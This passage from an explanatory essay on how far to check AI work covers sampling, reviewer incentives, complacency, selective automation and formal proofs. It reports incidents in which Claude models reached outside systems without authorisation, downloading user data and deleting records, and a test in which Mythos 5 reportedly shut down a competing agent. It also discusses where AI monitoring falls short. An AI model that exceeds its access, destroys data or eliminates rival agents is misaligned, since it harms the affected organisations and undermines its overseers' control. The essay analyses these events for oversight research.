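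Security incidents at Anthropic illustrate both missed failures and shared causes. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what the models did, in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The scan left out some transcripts that it should have included. Anthropic found these in August, while collecting material to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

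Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. All four had occurred in tests built by one outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.

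Most of the 481 million transcripts came from settings where nothing comparable to the four incidents could have happened, so it would be a mistake to read the figures as a failure rate of one in 120 million. The relevant question is how often the models behave this way when they have access but believe they don't, and far fewer cases are useful for answering it. The second scan also relied on Claude to judge the flagged transcripts, and an error in that judgment could affect many of them at once.

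### Sampling instead of stopping

The firm also learns its error rate from these checks. If it stops checking because the rate has fallen to 0.5%, it will go on assuming that figure, even if the rate changes, until something goes wrong badly enough for outsiders to notice.

Checking a random sample is cheaper than checking everything. Suppose the firm prepares 1,000 returns a week and checks 50 of them. At an error rate of 0.5%, and leaving aside wrong overrides and million-dollar errors, it loses $700 a week on these checks, compared with $14,000 if it checked every return. Suppose a change in the law then raises the error rate to 5%. Over four weeks, accountants who catch 60% of errors would find about six in the sample, compared with fewer than one on average at the old rate. If the firm treats three or more as an alarm, it has a 94% chance of noticing the change within four weeks, and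 about a 2% chance of a false alarm in any four weeks when nothing has changed.

Without the sample, the firm might find out from the tax authority after twenty weeks. Full checking at the new error rate is worth $40,000 a week, so learning sixteen weeks earlier would save $640,000, enough to pay for about seventeen years of sampling. The figures are invented, but sampling is likely to save much more than it costs in many real cases, because a small sample costs little and a rise in errors can go unnoticed for a long time.

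Shared errors are easier to find by sampling. If the AI makes the same mistake on 100 of the week's 1,000 returns, the accountants have about a 95% chance of catching at least one in a sample of 50, and that one can lead them to the rest. Sampling loses this advantage if the accountants have misunderstood the rule in the same way as the AI.

The sample should be random because accountants who choose for themselves will look at returns that seem suspicious. That may catch more errors per hour, but it gives a poor estimate of the total number of errors and never tests the returns that look fine. A firm can check both a random sample and the suspicious returns, and keep the two sets of results apart.

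Sampling is much less useful against rare disasters. At 50 returns a week, the firm would need more than eleven years to check 30,000 returns and about nineteen to check 50,000. Meanwhile, it would file 95% of the dangerous returns unread. So a firm can reasonably relax its checks for ordinary errors after checking a sample, but it needs another reason to believe that disastrous ones won't happen.

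### What the confidence is based on

AI developers are in this position with the worst outcomes they consider. They can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe by waiting to see how many occur, so they argue from what they know about their models. For example, one section of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* concludes that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Misalignment means that a model has aims or tendencies its developers did not intend. Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. It then considers how likely the models are to be misaligned and how well its safeguards would limit the damage.

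METR reviewed this section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or on its training having made the models safe, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

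The review was fairly light. It was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication, although Anthropic removed nothing. The review is not evidence that the models were dangerous, but it separates two easily confused reasons for trusting a system, that it wouldn't cause a disaster and that it couldn't. The second is often the better reason at any given moment, since researchers can give a model a difficult task and see whether it fails, assuming it is trying. It applies only to the models they tested, though, and developers are working hard to make the next ones more capable.

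Under the rule for checking, growing capability can strengthen or weaken the case for a check. It lowers the rate of ordinary mistakes, which is why people become more confident. It can also raise L, because a more capable system can do more damage and its operators give it more important work, and lower d, because its work is harder to check. If the probability of a disaster was low mainly because the system couldn't cause one, that probability may rise too. The same improvement can therefore justify fewer checks for typos and more checks for sabotage.

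Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* ("Mythos 5 'stops at nothing', 'deceives humans', 'eliminates rivals': Anthropic raises its frontier AI risk rating by one level"). According to the article, the change reflected the models' behavior in deliberately extreme tests, where Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, shut down a competing agent.

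Capabilities are also growing faster. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The company appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. METR's staff disagreed about some of this, and Anthropic's redactions limited the detail they could publish.

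A second METR review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers AI that automates AI research and is similarly mixed. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. If they can, a finding of low risk that depends on limited capability needs to be reassessed for each new model, preferably before the company relaxes oversight of that model.

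### Dividing the work between people and AI

For everyday tasks, a firm can often measure how far to trust an AI in each case. It can then apply the rule for checking to each output, not only to the average. Suppose again that 5 of 1,000 tax returns are wrong, but that 4 of the 5 are among 50 returns the AI marks as uncertain. Checking all 1,000 loses a net $14,000. Checking only the 50 costs $1,000 and saves $4,800 on average. Letting the AI decide some cases alone and sending the rest to people is called selective automation.

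In the working paper *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised January 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested selective automation on fact-checking. They used statements based on Wikipedia that other people had already labelled true or false. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, estimated the probability that each statement was true, without internet access. The researchers then adjusted these estimates so that, for example, 70% of the statements given a probability of 70% were true. Participants, recruited online in the United States, could use Google. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance at a lottery prize that rewarded accuracy.

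In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each, always with the AI's probability shown. They were right 73.5% of the time. If they had always accepted the answer the AI rated more likely, they would have been right 73.3% of the time, so their own judgment seemed to add almost nothing on average.

The averages don't show how much the results varied with the AI's confidence. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, following it was no better than tossing a coin, but participants were right 62% of the time. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, participants did worse than if they had followed it, again because they wrongly overrode it too often.

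Agarwal and colleagues used these results to design rules for dividing the work. They assumed that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they are told, not on how the system chose their cases or worded the message. If that is right, measuring accuracy at each probability once is enough to predict how people will do under untried arrangements. They calculated that the best arrangement was for the AI to decide alone when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and for people to decide the rest after seeing the AI's probability.

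The second stage tested this arrangement and four others on new participants, each of whom judged eight statements under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
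| People decide everything and see one of three levels of probability | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything without the AI's probability | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Selective automation did best, and the predictions were close to the results. The largest error was for people working without the AI's probability, who did better than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because the statements on which the AI was confident were also slightly easier for people, which slightly violates their assumption.

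Full automation was 73.3% accurate, 1.6 percentage points below the best arrangement, because it accepted the AI's answer even where the AI was close to guessing and people could find information it lacked. Keeping people on every case also did worse than the best arrangement, because it involved them even where the AI was confident and they were less accurate than it was. In principle, someone who can see the AI's probability should never do worse than the AI, because she can always follow it. So when accuracy is the only goal, the only reason to automate a decision is that people make poor use of that probability.

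They did so mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. Of the statements that first-stage participants rated as definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimated that participants gave about the right weight to the AI's probability but too much to their own impressions. Telling reviewers to trust the AI more might therefore be the wrong remedy.

Showing people the AI's probability in the uncertain cases also made almost no difference, because a probability near 50% contains little information. The gain was 0.2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. Almost all of the benefit came from assigning each case to whichever was better at it, the person or the AI, rather than from having them work on it together.

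The experiment maximised accuracy without accounting for people's time, but its figures allow a rough estimate of how long each extra correct answer took. Under the best arrangement, people spent an average of about 20 seconds per statement, counting the automated ones as zero, compared with about 45 seconds when they judged every statement with the AI's help. This arrangement produced 16 more correct answers per 1,000 statements than full automation, or one for every 21 minutes of work. An extra correct answer would be well worth that time in medical diagnosis, but probably not in sorting junk mail.

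It is less clear how far these results extend to other work. GPT-4o without a search engine is much weaker than current systems, and a better fact-checker would leave fewer uncertain cases in which people could help. The labels were also imperfect. Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 statements themselves, disagreed with three of the labels and couldn't settle three other statements. This uncertainty probably affects all the arrangements about equally, but it is large compared with a difference of 1.6 points.

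The experiment also counted every mistake the same. Under selective automation, nobody checks the cases in which the AI is confident, including those it gets wrong. That is reasonable when each error is just one wrong label, but a firm with a million-dollar error among its confident cases would need a different rule, or would at least need to check a random sample of them.

The method also depends on knowing the correct answers. The researchers needed them to adjust the AI's probabilities, to find where people did better than the AI, and to choose the cut-offs of 33% and 69%. When an AI proposes a new drug, or a change to a large program whose effects nobody fully understands, the correct answer may arrive years later or never. The AI can still give such work a 95% probability of being correct, but without known answers nobody can test whether it is right 95% of the time. Researchers could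 use answers from easier tasks instead, but they would have to assume that the AI's confidence is as reliable on the harder ones.

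## Why reviewers check less carefully as AI errors become rare

A reviewer may catch a smaller share of errors as an AI improves, although the rule for deciding whether to check its work treats her detection rate as fixed. Careful checking takes effort and earns her little when nearly every output is right, so she has less incentive to do it. People also tend to miss things that seldom appear, even when they are looking for them. Better pay might solve the incentive problem, but it may do little for lapses that the reviewer doesn't notice.

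### Pay that depends on accuracy

An employer usually can't see how hard a reviewer is thinking, so it has to pay her for results. But if the AI is nearly always right, she gets good results by approving everything. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, the pay needed to keep her vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. A firm may then rationally delay adopting a better AI, run it without oversight and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable one, even where a careful person and the AI would produce the best work together.

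In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version. In their model, the AI is wrong with probability p, and the reviewer chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1. More effort is more burdensome for her but gives her a better chance of catching an error. She corrects any error she catches and otherwise submits the AI's output unchanged.

In their simplest example, her chance of catching an error equals e, and the effort costs her e²/2, which we can take to be in dollars. Catching half the errors therefore costs her 12.5 cents per output. Suppose the employer pays her R dollars for each output that turns out to be correct. An output is wrong only if the AI made an error and she missed it, so her expected gain per output is

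R × (1 − p × (1 − e)) − e²/2

A little more effort raises her expected pay at the rate R × p and her costs at the rate e. She does best when these rates are equal, at e = R × p. To keep her effort at 0.5, the employer has to set R at 0.5/p.

| AI's error rate | Reward per correct output | Average pay per output | Pay per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $4.75 | $95 |
| 1% | $50 | $49.75 | $9,950 |
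| 0.1% | $500 | $499.75 | $999,500 |

Her effort costs her 12.5 cents in every row. Almost all of her pay is for outputs the AI got right without her. At an error rate of 0.1%, she would earn an average of $499.50 per output by approving everything, and checking adds only 25 cents.

Yin and colleagues prove that under any linear payment scheme of this type, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. Spot checks don't help, because an employer that pays only for the outputs it inspects has to pay more for each one. More complicated schemes, such as a bonus for reaching a target or for agreeing with other reviewers, may be cheaper. For a reviewer who doesn't mind risk, the lower limit on pay under these schemes still grows without bound as errors become rarer, but only with the logarithm of 1/p. Reducing the error rate from 10% to 0.1% multiplies 1/p by a hundred but its logarithm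 only by three.

This general result is limited because the proof requires a single payment rule to work at every error rate. An employer who knows the error rate can write a rule to suit it. At an error rate of 0.1%, paying about $824 for every batch of 1,000 outputs without a single error would also keep effort at 0.5 and cost only about 50 cents per output. But the employer would have to verify all 1,000 outputs, and the reviewer would lose the whole bonus 39% of the time despite working as hard as intended.

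The model also rules out fines. If the employer paid 37.5 cents per output and fined the reviewer $500 for each missed error, she would again choose an effort of 0.5 and would average 12.5 cents per output after fines. But one fine would cancel her pay for more than 1,300 outputs, and few people would accept such a job. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, likewise assume that employers can impose only limited losses on workers. They find that AI makes high effort more expensive to sustain because it eases satisfactory work the most.

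A bounty for each error the reviewer corrects would also avoid the problem, since she would earn nothing for outputs the AI got right. At an error rate of 0.1%, a bounty of $500 would cost the employer an average of 25 cents per output. But she would collect it only about once in 2,000 outputs, so she would have to work carefully for a long time without pay.

### Paying for seeded errors

The remedy that Yin and colleagues propose makes the bounties smaller and more frequent. The employer deliberately plants errors in a small share of the outputs and pays a bonus for each planted error the reviewer corrects. If it plants errors in 5% of outputs and pays $10 for each correction, her expected gain per output is

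0.05 × $10 × e − e²/2

which is highest at e = 0.5. The AI's own error rate doesn't appear in the formula, so she makes the same effort whether the AI is wrong once in ten outputs or once in a thousand. The bonuses cost the employer 25 cents per output on average. Because she can't tell which errors are planted, she has to check everything with equal care.

Seeded errors keep the reviewer working, but her work may not be worth its cost. When the AI's error rate is 10%, the employer pays about $5.30 in bonuses for each real error she catches. At 0.1%, it pays about $530, plus the cost of preparing the seeded errors.

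The scheme needs seeded errors that resemble real ones. If the planted errors are all arithmetic slips while the AI's real errors come from misreading the rules, a reviewer can earn her bonuses by checking only the sums. The employer also has to know the right answer, which is easy for tax returns that experts have already worked through but not for research that no one fully understands yet. Sometimes the employer can instead break work it believes to be correct, for instance by reversing a condition in a program. It then needs to know only that the change is wrong, although it still has to guess what the AI's real errors look like. As an alternative, Yin and colleagues suggest choosing tasks on which the AI is known to fail, but they warn that this can distort the mix of cases.

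The employer must also remove the planted errors that the reviewer misses. Among 1,000 outputs there would be 50 planted errors, and she would miss about 25. At an error rate of 0.1%, the AI would make only about one error of its own in those outputs. If the employer left in just one of the 25, it would add about as many errors as the AI had made.

Another problem is the assumption that reviewers never spoil correct work. In a task with yes-or-no answers, a reviewer could reverse all of the AI's answers. She would be wrong almost every time, but she would collect every bonus and earn 50 cents per output for no effort, compared with 12.5 cents for honest checking after the cost of her effort. The employer would therefore also have to penalise wrong overrides, perhaps by including outputs it knows are correct.

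Yin and colleagues tested their scheme only on simulated reviewers who behaved as the model assumes. Combined with a method for choosing which cases to send to people, the scheme produced equally precise estimates for about 80% less money on survey data and 70% less on protein data. It could achieve these savings in practice if people respond to bonuses as the simulated reviewers did, which only an experiment with real reviewers could establish.

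### When a better AI makes the result worse

A reviewer who checks less carefully as the AI improves might cancel out the improvement. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, show that an organisation may therefore prefer a less reliable AI, even if the better one costs no more.

In one model, a person and an AI both look for a good project. The AI finds one with probability E, and the person finds one with probability e, which depends on her effort. The better the AI is, the less her search matters, so the less effort she makes. In one example, where she and the organisation want the same thing, she chooses e = 1 − E. They fail only if both searches fail, which happens with probability E × (1 − E). Without the AI, the person always succeeds. With an AI that succeeds half the time, they fail 25% of the time, and with one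 that succeeds 90% of the time, they fail 9% of the time. Only a perfect AI does as well as no AI, and the organisation would then let it decide.

This result depends on the person being very good at the job. If effort were twice as burdensome for her, she would succeed only half the time on her own, and every improvement in the AI would raise their joint success rate. More generally, Athey and colleagues show that the organisation always prefers a better AI if the person's effort doesn't respond too strongly to it, or if her aims differ enough from the organisation's.

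In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who can do a task herself, delegate it to an AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. They predict that two workers with almost the same abilities may behave very differently. In their main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%, and a success is worth 14 units more to her than a failure. Doing the task herself therefore gains her an average of 1.4 units over delegating it unchecked. If the work takes effort worth 1.3 units, she does it herself. If it takes 1.5, she delegates it, and if she is also bad at finding the AI's errors, she doesn't check the result. A small difference in effort can thus reduce the success rate from 75% to 65%. Delegating leaves her better off, but her employer, which loses more from a failure, may be worse off.

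In this model, the worker switches abruptly from doing the work by hand to delegating it. Once she delegates, her checking declines smoothly as the AI improves. The formulas in the example give the following detection rates for a worker who is better at finding errors and needs 2 units of effort to redo a task.

| AI's error rate | Share of AI errors the worker catches |
|---|---|
| 35% | 59% |
| 20% | 46% |
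| 10% | 23% |
| 6% | 1% |
| Below 5.9% | 0% |

An employer might still experience this as a sudden change, since a drop in the error rate from 10% to 5% is enough to end checking altogether. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) describes a class of cases where, under different assumptions, effort does fall abruptly once the AI's reliability passes a threshold.

In all these models, the worker's behavior depends on how reliable they believe the AI to be. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives misperceptions of reliability as part of the reason a better AI may not produce better joint results. Huang and colleagues also find that a worker who overestimates the AI delegates too much. If an AI improves at the tasks people notice, they could therefore check it less on tasks where it hasn't improved.

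### Experiments with better and worse AI

The best-known test of these ideas is an experiment by Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022). He hired 181 professional recruiters, who each screened 44 applications for a software job and judged only the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with one of three versions of an AI, and told those with AI how accurate their version was. Recruiters practised on 12 applications with feedback, then judged the other 32 without feedback. More accurate recruiters earned a larger bonus, up to $20.

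The results below leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check and adjust for differences in the recruiters' backgrounds.

| AI assistance | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| "Bad" AI, about 75% accurate | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| "Good" AI, about 85% accurate | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect AI, over 99% accurate | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

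Recruiters were about one percentage point more accurate with the bad AI than with the good one, but that difference could easily be chance. On a second measure of accuracy, which took their confidence into account, they also did better with the bad AI, and the difference was of borderline statistical significance. The difference in time was much clearer. Recruiters with the good AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, while those with the bad AI spent ten seconds more. The bad AI seems to have increased recruiters' effort, rather than the good one reducing it.

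Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the good AI would have been about 85% accurate on its own, so the recruiters who used it made its results much worse. He also notes that the instructions said the good AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the bad one had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". This wording, rather than the stated accuracy, may have caused the effect. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but he is more optimistic about the difference in time.

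Later experiments have found less reason to prefer a worse AI. In an August 2026 version of their fact-checking paper, Agarwal and colleagues report that people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. But they estimate that the reduced effort made people's own information only slightly less precise. When a person had to decide, the best policy was still to show her the AI's full estimate. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) found in a lie-detection experiment that people's final accuracy tended to rise weakly with the quality of the AI advising them.

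The experiments may differ because the fact-checkers saw the AI's probability for each statement and could save their time for the uncertain ones, whereas Dell'Acqua's instructions gave recruiters only an overall accuracy. The fact-checkers also learned the right answer after every statement. Time is also an imperfect measure of checking, because if the first half-minute of a web search usually settles the question, a person can cut the search short without losing much.

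Neither experiment tested rare errors. The good AI was wrong on about 15% of applications and the fact-checking AI on about 27% of statements, so participants who paid attention would have come across an error every few minutes. In the simple model of Yin and colleagues, if the reward stays fixed, cutting the error rate from 25% to 15% lowers effort by 40%, while cutting it from 1% to 0.1% lowers effort by 90%.

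There is also little direct evidence that people deliberately neglect their checking. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people who checked labels suggested by an AI and found only a weak tendency to report fewer errors to save work. They were slightly more accurate when they had to correct the errors they found (68%) than when they did not (66%).

### Missing errors while trying to find them

Even a reviewer with good incentives has to notice the error. Psychologists have found that people searching cluttered pictures for a particular kind of object miss a larger share of those objects when they are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in images similar to X-rays of airport luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did,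 and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Some of the misses may occur because people get into the habit of pressing "no" too quickly. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, the effect of rarity largely disappeared. In harder searches, however, Wolfe's group found that people kept missing rare targets even when they could correct themselves.

Further experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in 2007 suggest that people remain able to tell targets from other objects, but demand more evidence before they report a rare one. They therefore miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms. A reviewer of AI outputs who did the same would wrongly override the AI less often. The shift is harmful mainly where missing an error is far worse than raising a false alarm, as with a weapon in a suitcase.

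These results come from searching pictures, which differs from finding a flaw in a legal argument or a computer program. Someone reading a program has to work out what it does, and an error may have no distinctive appearance. The low-prevalence effect could be weaker in such work, or it could be stronger because the reader has more points at which to stop looking.

Automation complacency, meaning reduced monitoring of a system that is usually right, is closer to the reviewer's situation. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), volunteers steered and managed the fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers had to step in when the system missed a fault. They caught about 33% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it alternated between high and low reliability. But when monitoring the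 gauges was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures.

So the volunteers were able to monitor the system, but gave it less attention when they had other things to do. That can be a sensible way to divide attention, so complacency is hard to separate from the effect of incentives. The result also suggests a remedy other than pay, which is to give reviewers fewer other duties while they check. This would help less where checking is already the whole job and the problem is boredom.

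An AI's answer can also mislead someone who is paying attention. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes studies in which nurses judged whether patients were having an emergency. When the AI's prediction was misleading, they misjudged cases that nurses without AI handled easily. The researchers' further analyses suggest that this happened because the nurses couldn't reliably recognise when the AI was wrong, not because they lacked effort. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites a 2023 study of mammograms in which inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong.

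The nurses did worse than they would have done alone, but the mammogram figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they include both the help from the right ones and the harm from the wrong ones. *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), like the nurse result, compares aided with unaided work. When the AI misjudged whether a video game had a defect, testers were right 20.3% of the time with its help and 32.2% without it.

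Showing people an AI's answers doesn't always do this much harm. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants answered 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. One form of assistance, "Top-2", raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and made no significant difference where it was wrong. But when participants saw the AI's outputs directly, they still adopted its wrong answers more often than not. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues found that people who re-checked published research with AI assistance detected fewer major errors than those without it, although most other outcomes were no worse.

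The harm in these cases does not depend on errors being rare. A wrong answer can mislead the reviewer even if she has already seen many others that day. When errors are rare, the problem is worse because she gets less practice at recognising them, and because each correct answer gives her another reason to trust the next.

Seeded errors may therefore help even without a bonus. If an employer plants errors in 5% of outputs, a reviewer who would have encountered one error in 1,000 outputs encounters about one in 20. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 experiments that short periods of practice with frequent targets and full feedback kept people more alert to rare targets afterwards. To find out why its reviewers miss errors, an employer could give all of them seeded errors with feedback but offer only half of them a bonus for catching the errors. If both groups improved equally, the problem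 was probably attention. If only the group offered the bonus improved, it was probably incentives.

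## What could make a task safe enough for lighter oversight

Reviewers have limited attention, and it fades when errors are rare, so an organisation has good reason to supervise an AI less closely on some tasks. A task might qualify because little can go wrong, because people can undo the mistakes, or because they can easily test whether the result is right. It might also qualify because the AI has a good record at that kind of work or has no access to anything it could damage. These reasons can all be sound, though they can also mislead an organisation about whether a task is safe.

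### Small or reversible harm

If the wholesaler's AI mislabels a storeroom shelf, somebody spends an extra minute searching, and checking every label would take more time than it saved. An article on Mondaq, a site for legal and business commentary, sorts AI agents by how hard they are to follow and how much damage they could do. It advises companies to start with personal assistants that work in mailboxes and file servers, where companies can usually recover even if the agent deletes something important.

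A task whose usual mistakes are minor can still produce a serious one, though. Most of the mail that an AI assistant misfiles will be newsletters, but one day it may misfile a letter from the tax authority with a deadline. The organisation may also overlook losses that fall on other people. Wrongly refusing a $40 refund costs a shop almost nothing, but the customer may have needed the money for groceries.

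Reversibility helps because the harm from a mistake is limited to the damage done before somebody finds it and the work of undoing it. Suppose the AI enters a wrong price and the wholesaler overpays by $50 a day. The firm loses about $1,500 at most if the bookkeeper reviews the accounts monthly, but $18,250 if nobody looks for a year. Reversibility is therefore a reason to check actions afterwards instead of beforehand, but they still need to be checked.

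Some actions are only partly reversible. In one of the security incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, a Claude model downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records. A company can often restore deleted records from a backup, but it can't undo the download.

### A cheap and independent test

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. A person looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 could divide it by each prime number in turn, and would succeed on the 23rd attempt, with 83. Anyone given the answer, 83 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication, however unreliable its source.

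Most tests let some errors through. Let a be the share of wrong outputs that pass the test, and suppose that every correct output passes. If the AI's error rate is p, the share of wrong outputs among those that pass is

p × a / (p × a + 1 − p)

| AI's error rate | If no wrong outputs pass | If 1% of wrong outputs pass | If 30% of wrong outputs pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 0.25% | 7% |
| 99.9% | 0% | 91% | 99.7% |

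If an AI is wrong one time in five and only 1% of its wrong outputs pass a test, about one in 400 of the outputs that pass will be wrong. But the same test is nearly useless on a very hard problem, where the AI might make thousands of attempts and get almost all of them wrong, because most of the attempts that pass will still be wrong.

The 30% column shows why the test has to be independent. Suppose an AI writes programs and the tests for them, and 30% of its faulty programs result from misreading the instructions. Tests based on the same misreading will pass all of that 30%.

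A cheap test is usually worth running even when the AI is very reliable. If a test costs two cents per task and catches 99% of errors, and an uncaught error costs $2,000, the test saves money as long as the AI makes more than about one error per 100,000 tasks. So a cheap test can justify fewer checks by people, but it is rarely a reason to check less overall.

### The computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

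Mathematicians have come close to a test that no wrong output passes. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents rewrote a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check whether each step follows from the axioms of mathematics. According to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory whose researchers helped build the platform the agents used, the work took 11 days and produced 13 million lines of code, with 29,500 intermediate theorems.

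Reading the whole proof at ten seconds a line would take a person about 18 working years. People can know that the theorem follows from the axioms without reading it all or considering how the agents worked. This is true even though about 7% of the substantive lines in the finished proof come from early attempts, which failed because the agents lost track of the project.

People check such proofs slowly and can easily miss errors. When Wiles first presented a proof in 1993, several mathematicians spent two months checking it before a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took a year to repair. Lean would not have accepted a proof with that gap. AI makes the problem worse because it can produce plausible but incorrect proofs that people struggle to verify. Geo News' *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) reports that mathematicians warned of this in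 June in the Leiden Declaration, a statement about AI.

People still have to trust the checking program and the axioms, and confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Suppose the wholesaler wants a proof that its payment software always pays suppliers exactly what it owes them. An engineer writes the requirement as "the amount paid minus the amount owed equals zero", with amounts in whole cents. If she uses Lean's natural numbers, subtraction never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Software that underpaid every supplier would meet this requirement, and the proof would be valid.

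For Fermat's theorem this danger is small, because the statement is one line long and involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. Anthropic also used a program to confirm that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean proofs. The 29,500 intermediate theorems don't need the same scrutiny, because a badly worded theorem that Lean has accepted can't make the final one false. It could still mislead someone who reused it elsewhere. Proving that a large program is "safe" would be much harder, because defining "safe" precisely could take as much judgment as checking the program.

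### Correct answers that nobody understands

A proof can be correct without giving mathematicians the understanding they wanted from it. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, the solution to a famous problem was a sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians discussed and simplified until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear this will stop if companies announce results faster than anyone can absorb them.

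The medallists have in mind work like OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*, the paper is 166 pages long but contains little of the explanation mathematicians usually provide. One of the medallists, Hugo Duminil-Copin, compares this to being airdropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it.

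Even a failed attempt can teach something. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's theorem when he was about 11. He failed, but he discovered that if you list the cubes and repeatedly take the differences between neighbours, you reach a row of sixes.

"Two responses to 'A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics'" (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) contains replies to the declaration by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, and Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich. Nguyen argues that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they haven't fully digested, some with proofs too long for any one person to absorb. He therefore sees computer-verified machine proofs as an addition to the mathematical toolkit. Doğan agrees with the medallists that understanding is the point, but he finds it strange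 that a profession that has long rewarded people for the number of papers they publish should blame machines for being good at producing results.

Nguyen has a good answer to doubts about whether it is safe to use a theorem whose proof nobody has read, but he doesn't show that people will go on to understand it, which is the medallists' main worry. Whether oversight requires that understanding depends on what the work is for. If the wholesaler needs a delivery schedule without clashes, a program can confirm that there are none, and nobody has to know how the AI found the schedule. But if the staff will have to repair it when a lorry breaks down, they also need to understand it, and checking for clashes doesn't show whether they do. Anthropic doesn't think a formal proof should replace an explanation people can follow, though it says formal proofs may be the only feasible way to keep up with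 AI-generated mathematics.

### A good record and limited access

Past success can justify lighter checks if the new work resembles the old, but the resemblance is harder to judge than it seems. In the lecture slides *Mathematics and AI*, Alper (2025) quotes the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky's remark that a technical argument by a trusted author "is hardly ever checked in detail" if it is hard to check and looks like arguments known to be correct. An error in such an argument can go unnoticed for years because people trust the author's record.

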